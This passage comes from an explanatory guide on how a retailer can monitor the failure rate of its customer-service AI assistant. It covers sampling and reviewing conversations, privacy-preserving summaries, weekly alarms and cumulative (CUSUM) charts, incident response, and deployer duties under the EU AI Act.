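The retailer still needs the random sample because it includes the kinds of failure that the judge can't detect, and because its result doesn't change when the vendor changes the judge. People should measure the failure rate by reading the random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and use the judge to find more failures to fix. A second person should reread everything the first reader marked as a failure and a tenth of the rest. If the retailer doesn't have about 40 hours a week for reading, it should still read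 the random sample, but only those flagged conversations that involve money, safety or personal data.

### Why complaints and ratings undercount failures

Customers who believe a wrong answer don't complain about it. A 2% failure rate means 800 failures a month. If a quarter of the affected customers notice and one in ten of those writes in, the retailer gets 20 complaints. If complaints double the next month, failures may have doubled, or the complaint form may have become easier to find.

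Pop-up surveys have a similar weakness. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore such surveys unless they are unhappy. Complaints are still worth reading individually, because they can expose faults that sampling misses. A fault that affects ten customers a week will appear in the random sample of 400 less often than every other week.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported on the first month of live use of a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI. It said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's chats. Satisfaction scores were on a par with those of human agents, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

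None of those three first-month figures is a failure rate, and all three can improve when a customer believes a wrong answer. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again. His remark also doesn't show how often the assistant was wrong.

Participants in NIST's workshops said that deployers have few incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary, which may explain why deployers publish so little.

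### Reading conversations without exposing customers

Customers give a returns assistant their addresses, and sometimes mention that they burnt a hand or are returning a dead relative's coat. Software can mask names, addresses and card numbers before reviewers see the text. A few named people can keep the ability to unmask these details in case the retailer has to contact the customer.

Masking can miss personal information, since software finds a phone number more easily than a phrase like "the week after my husband's funeral". Rao and colleagues cite research in which detectors of personal information mostly missed the sensitive content of sexual conversations. They also cite a warning that times and details of activity can identify someone even when no name appears. The retailer should therefore limit who can read the logs, record who does, and delete them on a fixed schedule.

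Another method lets staff see patterns without reading individual conversations. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see a title and the number of conversations for every group above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio works roughly like this. If the retailer saw a group called "asks whether a heater that smells is safe" with 62 conversations, it would have a good reason to write new test cases.

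The minimum group size protects customers, but it also hides rare faults. If the retailer hides groups smaller than 20, a fault that occurs in one conversation per thousand, about nine a week, won't appear in a weekly summary but could appear in a monthly one. Clio's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. They also say that the tool can't establish what a user intended. A summary such as "customer accepted the explanation" doesn't show whether the explanation was right, so reviewers still have to read some conversations in full.

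### A weekly alarm and a cumulative chart

With a normal failure rate of 2%, 400 random conversations contain eight failures on average. Some weeks will have five and others 12. The probability of at least 17 is

$$\sum_{x=17}^{400}\binom{400}{x}\,0.02^x\,0.98^{400-x} \approx 0.34\%$$

An alarm set at 17 failures goes off by chance about once in 300 weeks, or nearly six years. If the failure rate doubles to 4%, the average count rises to 16, and the alarm goes off in only about 43% of weeks. If the rate rises to 3%, the alarm goes off in about 10% of weeks, although that rise still means 400 extra failures a month.

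The weekly alarm ignores everything before the current week. A cumulative chart, which statisticians call a CUSUM, adds up the excess over several weeks. If $x_t$ is the number of failures in week $t$, the retailer calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 10)$$

and raises the alarm when $S_t$ reaches 10. Subtracting 10, slightly more than the normal eight, keeps the total near zero while nothing is wrong. Here are five weeks at a failure rate of 3%:

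| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Cumulative total | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The chart raises the alarm in week 5, although no week came close to 17. On average, the two methods compare like this, with the chart starting from zero:

| True failure rate | Wait for the weekly alarm | Wait for the cumulative chart |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarms) | About 300 weeks | About 360 weeks |
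| 3% | 10 weeks | 5½ weeks |
| 4% | 2.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |

So when the failure rate doubles, the chart hardly helps on average, but it does reduce the chance of a long delay. After four weeks at 4%, the weekly alarm has still not gone off in 10% of cases, compared with under 3% for the chart. The chart helps most with the smaller rise, where it gives warning almost five weeks earlier. At 92 extra failures a week, that prevents about 430 failures if staff fix the fault at once.

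Both methods depend on the estimated normal failure rate of 2%. Ten weeks of reading might find 80 failures in 4,000 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 2.5%. If the normal rate is really 2.5%, the weekly alarm will go off by chance about once in 40 weeks, and the chart will do so more often. The retailer should update the baseline as it reads more conversations, leaving out weeks with a known fault. It should also mark every product change on the chart and restart the chart from zero after dealing with an alarm.

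Neither method should delay action on a severe failure. One customer who sees another's address is enough.

### Finding the cause

An alarm can have causes that need opposite responses. Rewriting the system prompt won't help if the reviewers have simply become stricter. The retailer should first check its own list of recent changes, then run four tests, cheapest first:

| Suspect | Test | Result that points to it |
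|---|---|---|
| The judge or the reviewers | Mix 100 conversations scored months ago into this week's reading, without marking them | The old conversations now get more failures |
| The customers | Recalculate the failure rate using the earlier mix of topics | Most of the rise disappears |
| The documents | Replay the failed conversations with the documents as they stood before the rise | The failures disappear |
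| The model | Replay old conversations that went well, with their original prompt and passages | They now go wrong |

To check whether a change in customers' questions explains a higher failure rate, the retailer can recalculate the rate with the old mix of questions. Suppose the assistant fails in 6.5% of conversations about faulty goods and 1.5% of the rest. When faulty goods make up 10% of conversations, the overall rate is 2%. If a bad batch of boots raises that share to 30%, the overall rate rises to 0.3 × 6.5% + 0.7 × 1.5% = 3%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Recalculating with the old 10% share gives 2% again, so the change in questions explains the increase. Maiorano saw a similar effect in testing, where task success fell as the questions became harder. The retailer should still act on the alarm by improving the answers about faulty goods, because more of its customers are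 getting wrong answers.

This calculation detects only changes in the mix of topics. If customers start asking harder questions about the same topic, or someone posts a refund trick on a forum, the failure rate within that topic rises and the assistant looks worse even if it hasn't changed. Someone has to read the failures to find out why the rate rose.

Engineers should run each replay about five times on the isolated test copy. As in the side-by-side trial of a new model version, replays work best for the customer's first message. The endpoint tests described earlier provide separate evidence about the model. Engineers should finish the remaining tests even after a positive result, because the problem may have more than one cause.

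### Responding to an incident

One workshop participant complained that it was unclear what to do once monitoring finds an anomaly. The retailer should write its response plan beforehand and name who can act overnight.

1. Limit the harm. The person on duty can switch off the refund tool and leave the assistant answering questions, send one topic to staff, or take the whole assistant offline. None of these should need a manager's approval or a new software release, and staff should practise them every quarter.
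2. Save the logs and version numbers before anyone changes anything else.
3. Roll back whatever changed. If that was the model, restore its old prompt and filters too.
4. Search the logs for everyone affected.
5. Tell those customers what was wrong, what the right answer is and what the retailer will do about it.
6. Report a suspected model fault to the vendor, with times, request numbers, the model name and the shortest example that reproduces it. Remove customers' details first.
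7. Turn the incident into a regression test.

Suppose somebody uploads a draft policy at 5pm on a Friday that gives customers 14 days to return goods instead of 28. A reviewer notices at 10am on Tuesday, after nearly 4,900 conversations. The logs record which passages the assistant fetched, so a search shows that 410 conversations used the draft. The retailer restores the old policy within minutes and writes to those 410 customers, some of whom would otherwise have kept faulty boots. Without a record of the passages, staff would have to search thousands of conversations for every way the assistant might have phrased the deadline.

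### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

For most shops, the monitoring described so far is good practice, but the AI Act does not specifically require it. The Act does require such monitoring from deployers of "high-risk" systems. According to White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, high-risk uses include those in employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A returns assistant is probably not high-risk, but it could be if the retailer also used it to judge whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

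The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the text of the duties:

- Monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, and give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- If normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
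- After a serious incident, immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them and no other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.
- For the listed high-risk uses, tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A deployer that switches to a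 new model after the relevant date should get advice on whether that counts as a significant change.

A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. Under Article 73, providers normally have to report one to the authorities, but a deployer that can't reach the provider must report it instead. The law firm Steptoe gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the 2026 law didn't postpone it. But that law did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, so Article 73 seems to have little practical effect before December 2027.

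One duty already affects the retailer. Since 2 August 2026, people who interact with a chatbot must be able to tell that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that the chatbot's provider has this duty and must inform people no later than the first interaction. A retailer that builds an assistant and offers it under its own name is normally both the provider and the deployer. If it buys a finished assistant, the seller usually has the duty, but the retailer should check that nobody has removed the notice or given the assistant a human name that contradicts it.

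Deployers of high-risk systems will also need evidence that they keep their logs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A deployer can check this by asking an employee to find a particular conversation from five months ago, including the passages the system retrieved and the tool results.
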